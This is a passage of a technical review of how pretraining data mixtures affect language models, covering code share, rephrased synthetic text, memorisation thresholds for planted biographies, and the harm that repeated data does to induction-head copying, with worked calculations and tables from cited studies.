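Researchers have varied the share of computer code more often than the share of toxic text. Developers want code in the mixture so that models can program, and many believe it also improves reasoning.

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, used both main experimental designs. In their fixed-total runs, code replaced English web text and made up between 0 and 90% of 132 billion tokens. In their added-data runs, they kept all 132 billion tokens of English and added code, up to half of the total. They also trained controls in which the added tokens were more English, a comparison the 4chan experiment lacks. The models had 374 million parameters, and each condition had five seeds.

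In the fixed-total runs, accuracy on multiple-choice arithmetic rose until code made up 40 to 50% of the data, then tended to fall. The peak was more pronounced for numbers with more digits. In the added-data runs accuracy only rose, but those runs went no higher than 50% code, so they could not have shown a fall at higher shares. The fall may come from the loss of English, which a model needs to understand the question. At 90% code, only 13 billion tokens of English remain.

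The controls are most informative on two tasks that test whether a model can apply familiar rules to new combinations of words. When the task was to translate English sentences into a logical notation, code helped with new sentence structures. Petty and colleagues fitted a straight line to accuracy in each design. From no code to all code, the line rose 15 points in the fixed-total runs and 17 in the added-data runs, while accuracy fell slightly in the controls with extra English. The benefit therefore came from the code and not from longer training.

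Code had the opposite effect when the task was to turn active sentences into passive ones. Accuracy, estimated from the fitted lines, was about 64% when code made up half of the training tokens and about 82% for control models trained on the same number of tokens, all in English. Both models were trained on at least 132 billion tokens of English, so a shortage of English can't explain the gap.

Performance on general-knowledge questions also fell in both designs. Across the multiple-choice tasks in the fixed-total runs, code widened the differences between tasks (p = 0.0002) and increased the largest improvements, but its average effect did not differ significantly from zero. Whether code helped depended on the task, even for one model size and one source of code.

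*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) covers a similar range with larger models, of 4.2 billion parameters. Its mixtures ran from 0 to 90% Python code in steps of ten points, with C4 making up the rest and five seeds at each dose. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short description, the scores were:

| Python share | HellaSwag score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
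| 0% | 27.8 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 29.4 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 25.7 | 4.8 |
| 30% | 27.0 | 1.7 |
| 40% | 26.3 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 26.3 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 25.0 | 0.1 |
| 70% | 22.6 | 0.1 |
| 80% | 19.5 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 14.7 | 0.1 |

The highest score is at 10% Python, but the standard error of the score with no Python is three times the apparent gain, so this is not evidence of a peak. The decline from 60% onwards is far larger than the noise. The data fit a plateau followed by a fall, which is a monotonic curve. Python shares up to 50% did no clear harm to any of the language tasks, and they greatly improved performance on bAbI, a set of tasks that involve tracking a changing situation.

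### Where the 25% figure comes from

Developers are often advised to use around 25% code. One source is *To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025), which compared mixtures with a fixed total, using models of up to about 2.8 billion parameters. Compared with text alone, adding code gave relative improvements of up to 8.2% in natural-language reasoning and 4.2% in world knowledge. But Petty and colleagues report that in those experiments performance on language tasks declined once code exceeded 25% of the data, and that world knowledge suffered as code increased. A modest gain at low shares of code followed by a decline would mean that the dose-response curve has a peak.

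In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) reached a similar number, 15 to 25% code, from existing models. They trained a statistical model to predict benchmark scores from the documented design choices of 92 open models, which had between 11 million and 110 billion parameters. A higher code share went with better predicted scores on HumanEval, a programming test, and worse ones on several tests of language and common sense. They recommend the 15 to 25% range as a balance.

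Their range is therefore a compromise between two trends, like the optimum in the earlier example of two skills that each grow with their own share. It depends on how much a developer cares about programming. The range also comes from models that differ in many ways besides code. Some of the models with the most code, such as CodeGen, specialize in programming, and their developers were not trying to do well on common-sense questions.

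Liu and colleagues checked their conclusions by training models with 460 million parameters on 10 billion tokens each, with code shares of 10, 20, 25 and 30%. Loss on HumanEval solutions fell from 1.533 at 10% code to 1.350 at 20% and 1.331 at 25%, so most of the improvement came by 20%. Loss on Lambada, where a model predicts the last word of a passage, rose slightly over the same shares, from 3.406 to 3.419 and 3.426. These figures are consistent with a compromise between the two tasks near 20% code.

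The paper also puts the best share of code for language tasks alone at about 8%. The check can't confirm this, because no run had less than 10% code. The results for 30% code should also be set aside, because they appear to contain a copying error. They match the 25% results to three decimal places on three of the five tests, and the values for the other two tests are identical to each other.

These percentages are consistent with the 40 to 50% peak that Petty and colleagues found, because that peak was for arithmetic. The stage at which the model trains on code may also matter, and none of these percentages accounts for it.

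### Three doses and one straight line

In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models with 240 million and one billion parameters on nine mixtures, combining each of three sources of web text with 25, 35 or 45% code. They summarised the effect of code on each benchmark as a correlation between code share and accuracy.

A correlation cannot reveal a peak in this design. When three doses are evenly spaced, the slope of the best straight line is

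slope = (y₃ − y₁) / (x₃ − x₁)

where x is the dose and y the accuracy. The middle result does not appear in the formula. Suppose that accuracy is 50% at the low dose, 60% in the middle and 50% at the high dose. The correlation is exactly zero, as it would be if code had no systematic effect. With accuracies of 50, 60 and 54%, the correlation is 0.40, which looks like a modest benefit from adding code, although going from 35 to 45% lowered accuracy by six points. Averaging the three web sources at each dose doesn't help, since the middle average still drops out.

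A straight line cannot show a peak, however many doses a study tests. In Petty and colleagues' fixed-total runs, accuracy on five-digit arithmetic peaked near the middle of the range between no code and all code, but the line they fitted rises by 12 points across that range.

The correlations still show that effects differ between tasks. In the larger models, the correlation with code share was 0.51 for questions about social situations and −0.77 for questions about physical objects, although both are classed as common-sense tests. For MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was 0.12 in the smaller models and −0.68 in the larger ones. A developer using the smaller models as proxies would have expected code not to harm MNLI performance.

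But it is unclear whether code caused these differences. As code rose from 25 to 45%, web text fell from 65 to 25% and curated sources such as Wikipedia and scientific papers rose from 10 to 30%. The three shares changed in proportion to one another, so every score has the same correlation with code as with curated text, and the opposite correlation with web text. HellaSwag scores had a correlation of −0.8 or stronger with code at both model sizes. But in the Python sweep, where the rest of the data was all web text, they hardly changed between 30 and 50% code. The models and budgets differ, but this suggests that the loss of web text caused much of the drop in HellaSwag scores.

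Fan and colleagues report one reversal. They measured how well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy across four tests of inference between sentences. In the larger pretrained models, this alignment was −0.32 at 25% code, −0.64 at 35% and 0.26 at 45%. They describe the pattern as non-monotonic, but it is probably noise, since each score is a correlation over only four tests. After fine-tuning, alignment at the middle share also went from worst to best in the larger models and from best to worst in the smaller ones.

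### Rephrased web text

Synthetic text gives the clearest case of a peak when the total amount of training text is fixed. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to three billion parameters. They mixed unfiltered web pages with three kinds of text generated by a seven-billion-parameter language model: web pages rewritten in a clear, encyclopedia-like style, web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters. They measured loss on a varied collection of human-written English.

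Models trained only on rephrased text learned no faster than models trained only on web pages. When the data budget was large, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web pages reached the same loss five to ten times faster. A developer who tested only the two extremes would therefore conclude that rephrasing is not worth the cost.

The clinic's classifier can't explain this peak. Kang and colleagues looked at word frequencies and found that every source lacked some words that are common in the test text, which favours mixing. But the web pages had the widest vocabulary and matched the test text most closely, and they still did worse than the mixture, so coverage can't be the whole explanation. The team suggests a trade-off in which rewriting improves text quality but reduces variety. That is plausible, but they did not test it by varying quality and variety separately.

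To locate the best share, they trained about 400 further models, with 200 million to one billion parameters and between 1 and 50 billion tokens. How the best share changed with scale depended on the kind of synthetic text:

- For encyclopedia-style text, it stayed near 30%.
- For question-and-answer text, it fell from about 50% in the smallest runs towards 30% in the largest.
- For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale.

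The 30% figure is approximate. The fine-grained runs tested ten shares, but none between 20% and 50%, and the main runs tested only one in that range, 33%. The best share for encyclopedia-style text could therefore be 25% or 40%.

A small proxy run would misleadingly suggest leaving synthetic textbooks out almost completely. In models with one billion parameters, a one-third share of textbooks beat pure web text once training passed about 20 billion tokens, while a two-thirds share remained worse than web text alone. The regression models in the previous section predict that the best synthetic share falls as real data accumulates. This held for question-and-answer text, but the best share of textbooks rose.

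The best share of rephrased text at scale can also depend on whether model size or data budget is growing. With the model size fixed, extrapolating to larger data budgets slightly favoured two thirds rephrased text over one third. With the budget fixed at 50 billion tokens, extrapolating to larger models slightly favoured one third.

Using a larger model to generate synthetic text did not reliably improve results. In tests with up to 20% synthetic text, rephrasing by an 8-billion-parameter model gave better results than rephrasing by a 3-billion-parameter model, but a 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion one, and did worse on encyclopedia-style text.

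*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* puts the best share much higher, on a plateau between 60 and 80%. Part of the disagreement may arise because that paper measures benchmark scores, while Kang and colleagues measure loss on human writing, which penalises a model for picking up the generator's style even if it has learned the same facts. The generators and web text also differ, so only a sweep that measures both benchmark scores and loss on the same models could show how much of the gap comes from the choice of test.

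## Planted facts that are learned only above a threshold

In most of the code and rephrased-text experiments, scores changed gradually with the data's share of the training mixture, but memorising facts can depend on their share passing a threshold. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu and colleagues (2025) planted synthetic biographies in web text. Their models learned almost none of the biographies below a critical share, and most of them once the share was somewhat higher.

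### Synthetic biographies in web text

Each biography describes an invented person, with randomly chosen details such as a birth date, a university and an employer. A model can't infer these details from other text, so it has to memorise them. The team trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using the architectures of Pythia, an open family of language models. The experiments used a fixed-total design.

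A 70-million-parameter model trained on 320,000 biographies had near-zero recall when biographies made up at most 25% of the training mixture. Recall climbed at shares above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model trained on four times as many biographies had near-zero recall at shares up to 30% and about 80% recall at a 40% share.

Model size has a threshold too. With the share held constant, recall stayed very low as the models grew, then jumped at a critical size to cover most of the biographies. A data type can therefore appear to have no effect in a small proxy run even though a larger model would learn from it.

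These are threshold curves, not reversals, because recall never falls as the share of biographies rises. A data ablation comparing no biographies with a 20% share would show no difference in recall.

### Whether longer training helps

The models trained at low shares may have had too few exposures to each biography. If learning a biography takes a fixed number of exposures, halving the share should only double the training time required.

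Gu and colleagues tested this at a 20% share. They trained the 70-million-parameter model on 512 billion tokens, 16 times the usual length, with about 3,000 exposures to each biography. They trained the 410-million-parameter model on 128 billion tokens, four times the usual length, with about 200 exposures to each biography. Recall remained very low in both.

They also measured how long a model had to train to reach a set level of recall at different shares. This time rose at least exponentially with the inverse of the share. If the model needed only a fixed number of exposures to learn the facts, the time would rise in proportion to that inverse.

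This leaves open whether the threshold is absolute. If the time needed to learn the biographies is exponential in the inverse of their share of the mixture, the model would eventually learn them at any nonzero share, and the threshold would only mark where training becomes impractically long. If the time goes to infinity at some positive share, the model would never learn them below that share. A developer with a limited budget would see the same result in both cases.

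Gu and colleagues also found the effect when a model had to learn a procedure. In another experiment, they planted worked calculations of the slope of a line through two points. A model can't solve new problems of this kind by recalling old ones. Accuracy again jumped at a critical share and at a critical model size. This is weaker support for an explanation based on storage, however, because a calculation with several steps is correct only if every step is, so final accuracy can rise abruptly even when accuracy on each step improves gradually.

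### Why a model would leave the facts out

The planted facts would probably fit in the model. A biography of this kind contains perhaps 50 bits of information, so 320,000 of them need about 16 million bits. Allen-Zhu and Li found earlier that language models can store roughly two bits of knowledge per parameter, so a 70-million-parameter model could store about 140 million bits.

The team proposes that the biographies compete with web text for the model's limited capacity. They compare training to the knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited size with the most valuable set of items. The size of the bag is the model's capacity, and the value of an item is how much it lowers the average training loss.

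Suppose a model has M units of capacity, and each unit can store one biography. K equally common biographies make up a share r of the training data. Storing a biography lowers the loss on that biography by s. The loss on web text follows a power law, C + A × m^(−α), where m is the capacity used for web text and C is the loss that no amount of capacity can remove.

One more unit spent on biographies lowers the average loss by

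r × s / K

because a fraction r of the data is biographies, and one in K of those is the newly stored one. The saving is the same for the first biography as for the last.

One more unit spent on web text instead lowers the average loss by

(1 − r) × α × A × m^(−(α+1))

This saving shrinks as m grows, because the model picks up the most common patterns first and later ones are rarer.

If all the capacity is currently used for web text, then m = M. Storing the first biography is worthwhile only if its saving is the larger of the two, which means

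r / (1 − r) > (K/s) × α × A × M^(−(α+1))

Below this limit, storing no biographies gives the lowest loss. Above it, the best allocation shifts capacity from web text to biographies until one more unit would reduce the loss equally on either. Because each stored biography reduces the loss by the same amount, a small increase in the share can lead the model to store many more of them. At a second, higher limit, storing all K biographies is best, even though this leaves only M − K units for web text.

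When the critical share is small, 1 − r is close to 1, so the critical share is proportional to M^(−(α+1)). Larger models have lower thresholds because they have already learned the more valuable patterns in web text. To test this, Gu and colleagues trained models on biographies that appeared at different frequencies and recorded the frequency at which recall dropped off. That frequency fell as a power of model size, with an exponent a little above 1, which roughly matches the formula.

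The theory describes an optimal learner, which reaches the lowest loss possible with its capacity. Real training may fall short of this, and the theory doesn't predict how long training takes. The extended runs suggest that this shortfall doesn't cause the low recall at a 20% share, but they can't rule out an obstacle that persists even with 16 times the usual training.

### A worked case

In this example, a model has a capacity of 1,000,000 units, and its training data includes 200,000 biographies. Storing a biography lowers the loss on it by 0.3, α is 0.25, and more capacity could still lower the web loss by up to 2.

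- One more unit on biographies lowers the average biography loss by 0.3 / 200,000 = 0.0000015.
- One more unit on web text lowers the web loss by 0.25 × 2 / 1,000,000 = 0.0000005.

A unit is three times as valuable for biographies as for web text, before allowing for how often each appears. The two savings are equal when web text is three times as common, so the critical share is 25%. The best allocation at higher shares is:

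| Share of biographies | Biographies stored | Fraction of all biographies |
|---|---|---|
| 25% or less | 0 | 0% |
| 26% | 41,000 | 21% |
| 28% | 116,000 | 58% |
| 30% | 182,000 | 91% |
| 31% or more | 200,000 | 100% |

Nearly all of the response occurs within a range of six percentage points. The climb would start at a share of 12.3% if the model had twice the capacity, and at 1.8% if it had ten times the capacity.

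### Fewer facts in training, more facts learned

According to the formula, the critical share rises with the number of distinct biographies, because each one is then rarer. A developer who can't raise the share could therefore discard some of the biographies so that the rest appear more often.

In the worked case, a 20% share is too low for the model to store any of the 200,000 biographies. If the developer keeps a random 126,000 of them, the model stores all 126,000. With 140,000 it stores about 54,000, and with 150,000 or more it stores none. The number learned rises with the number of distinct biographies, then falls to zero.

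Gu and colleagues found this reversal in practice. They kept biographies at 20% of the 410-million-parameter model's training data, but used only a random subset of the 1.28 million. They then tested recall on the full set, including the people they had left out.

| Biographies kept | Recall on all 1.28 million | Equivalent number of biographies |
|---|---|---|
| 320,000 | 23.5% | 301,000 |
| 640,000 | 37.5% | 480,000 |
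| 720,000 | 39.8% | 509,000 |
| 800,000 | 1.2% | 15,000 |
| 1,280,000 | 0.4% | 5,000 (chance level) |

Discarding 44% of the biographies raised recall from chance level to almost 40%. The drop between 720,000 and 800,000 is far too large to be seed noise, although another seed might move it slightly.

The location of the drop also agrees with the earlier sweep over shares. The formula's critical quantity is r/(1 − r) divided by the number of biographies. By that measure, 720,000 biographies at a 20% share are as frequent as the full set at a 30.8% share, and 800,000 are as frequent as the full set at 28.6%. The model learned the subset of 720,000 but not the subset of 800,000, so the threshold for the full set should be at a share of about 30%. The earlier sweep put it just above 30%.

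Comparing two runs gives further evidence that repeating a fact many times is not enough for the model to learn it. In a run of 32 billion tokens with 320,000 biographies, the model saw each biography about 200 times and recalled 94% of them. In the extended run, it also saw each biography about 200 times, but it learned almost none of the 1.28 million biographies, which were spread through four times as much text.

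A second remedy is to add a compact version of each biography that lists only the facts. This makes each fact appear more often per token without discarding any facts. Both remedies also improved recall on Wikipedia biographies of real people.

The reversal depends on competition from other text. In *Capacity Matters* (2025), small transformers trained on facts alone always memorised more facts when the set was larger. They memorised 46,811 out of 50,000, 63,773 out of 70,000 and 86,776 out of 100,000, with the success rate declining slightly.

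Other studies find that too much distinct data reduces how much a model memorises, even without separate web text. Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026), in *Cram Less to Fit More*, show that when the training facts contain more information than a model can hold, it learns fewer facts correctly than it has capacity for. The shortfall is worse when some facts are much more frequent than others. They too recommend limiting the number of facts, and they use the training loss to choose which to keep. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) measured memorisation of ordinary text and found that it rises with the size of the dataset until the model reaches capacity, then falls as the model learns general patterns in place of details from individual passages. That fall is usually welcome, but not to a developer who plants facts and wants the model to retain the details.

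### Real facts and larger models

The threshold is easier to see than usual because the biographies were all equally frequent. Real facts vary widely in frequency, so raising the share moves them above the threshold a few at a time. The total number learned would therefore rise smoothly even if the model learned each fact abruptly. If the frequency of the k-th most common fact is proportional to k^(−z), the number of facts above a fixed threshold grows as the share to the power 1/z. With z = 1.23, a value estimated from the frequencies of scholarly concepts, doubling a small share would add about 75% more facts.

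That estimate of z comes from Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, who studied recall of real scholarly references. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, then checked automatically whether the papers existed, had correct details and were relevant. For 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, they fitted a formula that predicts quality, from 0 to 1, using model size and the number of papers on the topic:

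quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of papers, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. This curve is very gradual. For quality to go from 0.1 to 0.9, the model would need nearly a thousand times as many parameters, or the topic almost ten orders of magnitude more papers. In the 410-million-parameter experiment, by contrast, recall went from near zero to about 80% when the biographies became about 1.6 times as frequent relative to web text.

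The two results can both be right. Smith and colleagues explain their curve by assuming that a model recalls a fact only when the fact's signal exceeds the interference from other facts, so each fact has a threshold. A topic contains facts of many frequencies, and averaging over them smooths the curve. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B, which fits this explanation if larger models have lower thresholds.

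But many of the errors were partial. Of the references from the 8-billion-parameter model, 30% were fully correct and the checker could not verify 42% at all. Much of the rest were real papers with a wrong year, author or journal. A model can evidently store part of a record, so any sharp threshold probably applies to single details. The team also could not inspect the training data, so the number of papers is only a proxy for how often a topic appears in it. Smith and colleagues say a causal test would need pretraining runs that vary frequency and model size independently.

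Gu and colleagues also tested existing models on PopQA, a set of questions about real people, places and works. They measured how common each fact is by the number of views of its subject's Wikipedia page. The popularity needed for reliable recall fell as a power of model size, as their theory predicts. This supports the predicted scaling with size, but it doesn't show that learning is abrupt, because even a gradual rising curve crosses a chosen level of accuracy somewhere.

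Frequency alone doesn't determine which real facts a model knows. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts through pretraining and counted the passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer. Models recalled frequent facts better overall, but between checkpoints they learned 8% of the facts found in only one to ten passages and forgot 5.2% of those found in more than a thousand. A single frequency threshold would not produce this pattern, although passage counts don't show how clearly each passage states the fact.

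The closest controlled test with real facts found a peak instead of a threshold. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How to inject knowledge efficiently?*, took 28,108 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and removed web passages that already contained them. They then inserted each fact between 10 and 10,000 times into 58 billion tokens of web text and trained models with 137 million to 3 billion parameters. Accuracy on four-option questions rose with the number of insertions, then fell, and eventually dropped below that of models trained without the facts. They describe the curve as

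accuracy = a × F^b × e^(−cF)

where F is the number of insertions per fact and a, b and c are fitted constants. The peak is at F = b/c. It came at fewer insertions in larger models, and at more insertions when the team used 75 or 100 billion tokens of web text.

Both shifts fit the capacity account in part, since larger models need less exposure and a fact becomes rarer when there is more text around it. The account does not explain the fall, because it predicts that recall should stay high once a fact is common enough to store. If each fact takes ten tokens, the facts would make up only about 5% of the text at 10,000 insertions, so a shortage of web text is an unlikely cause. The models may instead have used capacity to memorize the exact wording of sentences they saw thousands of times, and then done badly when the test asked for the facts as answers to questions. Lv and colleagues found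 that varying the wording made little difference except in the smallest models, but they tested this only at 100 insertions per fact.

Web text can also help a model learn facts. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) trained existing models on model-generated study material based on documents, and found that mixing in ordinary pretraining data improved fact learning. The paper does not settle whether the extra text restores abilities that the study material had eroded, makes new facts easier for the model to learn, or helps for some other reason. Competition for capacity may matter less in these models, which have billions of parameters and have already learned from web text.

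Gu and colleagues conclude that a good mixture for a small model may be a bad one for a large model. *Domain2Vec* (2025) seems to contradict this. It trained models with 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters on mixtures of web pages and a knowledge-rich collection, varying the share of each from 0 to 100% in steps of 20 points. For any one test set, the ranking of the mixtures by loss was nearly the same at both sizes. But average loss mostly reflects common patterns, and it can change little when a model learns a set of rare facts. A developer who needs a model to know or not know particular facts has to test recall of those facts directly.

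## Circuit measurements in small transformers

If memorised text and general patterns compete for a model's capacity, a model that memorises more should get worse at something else. Researchers have looked for this loss in small transformers by measuring circuits, groups of components that together carry out one step of the computation. The best-studied circuit is the induction head, which lets a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in its prompt. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown et al., 2022) found that repeating a small part of the training data damages this ability, most at an intermediate number of repetitions.

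### How an induction head copies

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe two attention heads in different layers that work together. Suppose a prompt contains the tokens "Zadie", "Marsh", "laughed", "and", "Zadie". The model continues it in three steps:

1. A head in an early layer passes information from each token to the next. The position of "Marsh" now also carries the information that "Zadie" came before it.
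2. At the second "Zadie", a head in a later layer compares the current token with this information. It puts most of its attention on "Marsh", which followed "Zadie" last time.
3. The later head raises the probability of the token it attends to, so the model predicts "Marsh".

The later head is the induction head. The steps don't depend on which tokens are involved, so they work even on random sequences that never occurred in training. Hernandez and colleagues therefore treat copying as a form of generalisation rather than memorising a particular text.

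Random sequences also make induction heads easy to find. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, show a model n random tokens twice in a row and calculate each head's prefix-matching score as

score = (1/n) × sum of A(i, i − n + 1) for i from n + 1 to 2n

where A(i, j) is the fraction of the head's attention that goes from token i to token j. With the sequence p q r s p q r s, n is 4. At the fifth token, the second p, an induction head should attend to the second token, q. If it puts 90%, 80%, 70% and 80% of its attention in the right place at the last four tokens, it scores 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014 with 50 random tokens. In Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, about 3% of heads score at least 0.3 and some reach 0.98, according to *Induction Heads as an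 Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024).

The score measures only the second step. A head can attend to the right token without making the model more likely to predict it, so researchers also test copying directly.

Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads produce most in-context learning, the use of information in the prompt to solve a task without changing the model's weights. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This gap widened abruptly early in training, just as induction heads formed, and disabling the heads in small models shrank it. Their evidence for large models was only correlational.

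### Repeated text does most harm at intermediate counts

Hernandez and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens. In the main series, 90% of the tokens were unique and 10% came from a random subset of the same text, repeated many times. The dose is the number of repetitions. As it rises, the subset shrinks to keep the repeated share at 10%. Because the subset contains the same kind of text as the rest, these experiments don't cover repeating a scarce source to teach the model something new, where repetition also shifts the best mixture.

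Repeating some of the data either a few times or very many times raised the loss on unseen text only slightly. The worst case for a model with 800 million parameters was about 100 repetitions of 0.1% of the data, which raised its loss nearly to that of a model with 340 million parameters. Leaving out the repeated tokens would have done much less damage.

The most harmful number of repetitions depends on model size. At 1,220 repetitions, models with 10 to 100 million parameters performed like models 0.55 times their size, while a model with a billion parameters performed like one 0.8 times its size. At 122 repetitions, models with up to 100 million parameters were almost unharmed, and the damage was concentrated around a billion parameters. A developer using a 100-million-parameter proxy for a larger model would have concluded that 122 repetitions were safe.

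Every model got the same number of tokens, so the small ones trained for much longer than developers would now choose and the large ones for too short a time. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, corrected this by giving each model between a quarter and four times the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. They kept the repeated share at 10% and trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters.

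Loss again peaked at an intermediate number of repetitions at every model size. The worst count was almost inversely proportional to model size, falling from about 1,400 repetitions in the smallest model to about 155 in the largest, and it hardly depended on the length of training. If the trend continued, the worst count would drop below one repetition at around 60 billion parameters, which is impossible, so the trend must change before that size.

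At the peaks, loss was only 1.0 to 4.2% higher than without repetition, and 0.7 to 2.7% higher than at the worse end of the range. But loss falls so slowly with extra compute that even a small increase takes a lot of compute to make up. At its worst count, the largest model only matched a clean run that used two thirds of the compute. That estimate relies on a three-parameter curve fitted to six runs, so it is less certain than the reversal itself.

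### Copying suffers more than overall loss

Hernandez and colleagues tested copying by measuring loss on a prompt containing the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* eleven times in a row. They converted each result into an effective model size, the size at which a model trained on unique text would have the same loss. The table shows the damage at the most harmful number of repetitions when repeated text made up only 3% of the training data.

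| Measure | Reduction in effective model size |
|---|---|
| Loss on unseen text | at most 1.15 times |
| Prefix-matching score | 1.47 times on average |
| Loss on the copied paragraph | up to 3 times |

The paper reports the drop in effective size for prefix matching in three places. The drop is a factor of 1.47 in a figure caption and 32% in the summary, which are equivalent because 1/1.47 is 0.68, but it is 50% in the main text. The table uses 1.47 because two of the three agree.

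Copying degraded more than overall loss at every repeated share tested, but the prefix-matching score did so only at low shares. In two-layer models trained on 50% repeated text at the most damaging repeat count, loss on a paragraph did not fall at all as more copies of it appeared in the prompt. A passage of only 125 characters gave the same result, so prompt length did not cause the failure.

The failures could be large on individual predictions. In a passage about the Dursley family, a two-layer model trained on unique text gave a 68% probability to the "ley" in "unDursleyish", while the model trained on repeated text gave it 0.4%.

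One-layer models failed in similar ways, although they can't form induction heads and have to copy by a simpler method. After "Pot" in the same passage, the model trained on unique text gave "ters" a probability above 97%, while the model trained on repeated text gave it less than 4%. The harm from repetition is therefore not limited to induction heads. In a two-layer model, the team also checked whether the induction head had weakened or other heads were interfering with it, and found no clear evidence of either.

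### Whether memorising takes up the space

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that training rewards a model for memorising repeated text even when this makes it worse at everything else. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and one with 400 million about 2.2. Fully memorised text has a loss of zero. If the larger model memorises the repeated 10% and does as badly on the rest as a model half its size, its average training loss is

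0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly better than 2.0, so the trade pays off in training, though the model is much worse on new text.

The same reasoning limits how much damage can be worthwhile. If loss is a power law in model size that passes through these two figures, the limit is a reduction in effective size by a factor of about 1.25 at a 3% repeated share, 2.1 at 10% and 150 at 50%. The observed reduction was at most 1.15 at 3%, a little over 2 at 10%, and 10 at 50% for the 800-million-parameter model. These results are consistent with the explanation, although the limit at 50% is too high to be a meaningful test.

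The model also needs enough capacity to memorise the text. At the earlier estimate of two bits per parameter, a model with 800 million parameters can store 1.6 billion bits. Text with a loss of 2.0 contains about 2.9 bits per token, which gives the following requirements.

| Repetitions | Distinct repeated tokens | Capacity needed to memorise them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 billion | 180% |
| 100 | 100 million | 18% |
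| 1,000 | 10 million | 1.8% |

With ten repetitions, there is too much text for the model to memorise. With a hundred, the text fits but takes up a noticeable part of the model, and with a thousand, there is so little text that it takes up almost none of it. So the estimate puts the peak in about the right place. The peak again comes from two monotonic trends, because more repetitions make the text easier to memorise but also leave less of it.

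The size of the damage is harder to explain. A model that loses 18% of its capacity should perform like one 82% as large, not half as large. The newer runs fit the capacity explanation even less well. The 344-million-parameter model did worst with 4.5 million distinct repeated tokens, which by the same estimate would fill only about 3% of its capacity. Either models memorise text very inefficiently, or a shortage of capacity is not the main cause.

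### Double descent

Test error normally falls as a model grows or trains for longer. In double descent, it falls, rises and then falls again. The rise comes around the point where the model can only just fit its training data exactly. There, the model has little spare capacity, so it can fit every example only with an irregular function that predicts new ones badly. Beyond that point, it can fit the data with smoother functions. In the experiments in *How much do language models memorize?*, double descent began when the information in the training set exceeded the model's capacity.

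Hernandez and colleagues found that when 90% of the tokens were repeated, loss on unseen text fell, rose in the middle of training and fell again. With 50% repeated tokens, the loss levelled off for a long period instead of rising. The damage was greatest where the loss on the repeated text was approaching zero, which is when the model finishes memorising it.

The team measured that coincidence, the losses, the copying failures and the lower prefix-matching scores, but inferred that memorised text pushed out the copying circuits. It did not measure how many parameters the memorised text and the circuits each used, and lists this as future work.

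Chudnovsky and colleagues found a similar peak in linear regression, which has no attention heads to displace. Their regression uses only some of the inputs that determine the answer, so the effect of the missing inputs acts like noise. Every copy of a repeated example carries the same noise, but the regression weights the copies as if they were independent evidence. More copies therefore make the fit worse at first. The harm shrinks again once the repeated set is tiny, because a few examples can distort the fit in only a few directions. This more general effect may partly explain the damage to copying in language models.

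### Repetition within a passage

Hernandez and colleagues repeated whole passages during training. Repetition within a passage has a different effect, because the model can then lower its loss by learning to copy.

Aoyama and colleagues measured how much repetition a model needs in its training data. They trained 60 two-layer models, each with 50 million parameters, on artificial text based on English word-pair statistics. They varied two doses, frequency and reliability. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token A, where A was followed by a different token B. Reliability is how often B follows again when A reappears.

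Induction heads formed only when both doses were high enough, and reliability mattered more. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, induction heads formed. With the values swapped, they did not, even though repeated pairs were equally common in both texts. According to the fitted formula, the best head reaches a score of 0.5 when

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

That is a reliability of 37% at a frequency of 10%, and 89% at a frequency of 1%. On natural text, models that could see at most 16 tokens formed no induction heads, probably because few pairs recur within such a short span.

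These curves only rise, but the study reports one reversal, in the relation between when induction heads form and the model's final loss. As the batch size (the number of sequences per update) increased from 4 to 512, the heads formed after fewer updates. The final loss improved up to a batch size of 64, then got worse. Because the number of training tokens was constant, larger batches meant fewer updates, which probably explains the worse loss better than the timing of the heads does.

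Repeating some training examples can also help. In a regression task, *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) found that repetition helped a model learn sooner which tokens to attend to and improve sooner on non-repeated data. This is compatible with the findings of Hernandez and colleagues, since repetition could speed up early learning and still make a model perform worse at the end of a long run.

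### Copying and other in-context learning

The damage to copying would be more serious if other kinds of in-context learning depended on copying. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether they do, using a training method called HAPAX. It excludes from the training loss every token that an induction head could predict, meaning one that completes a pair of tokens already in the context. This excluded 31.7% of tokens. They trained models with a billion parameters on 41.7 billion tokens, with and without HAPAX.

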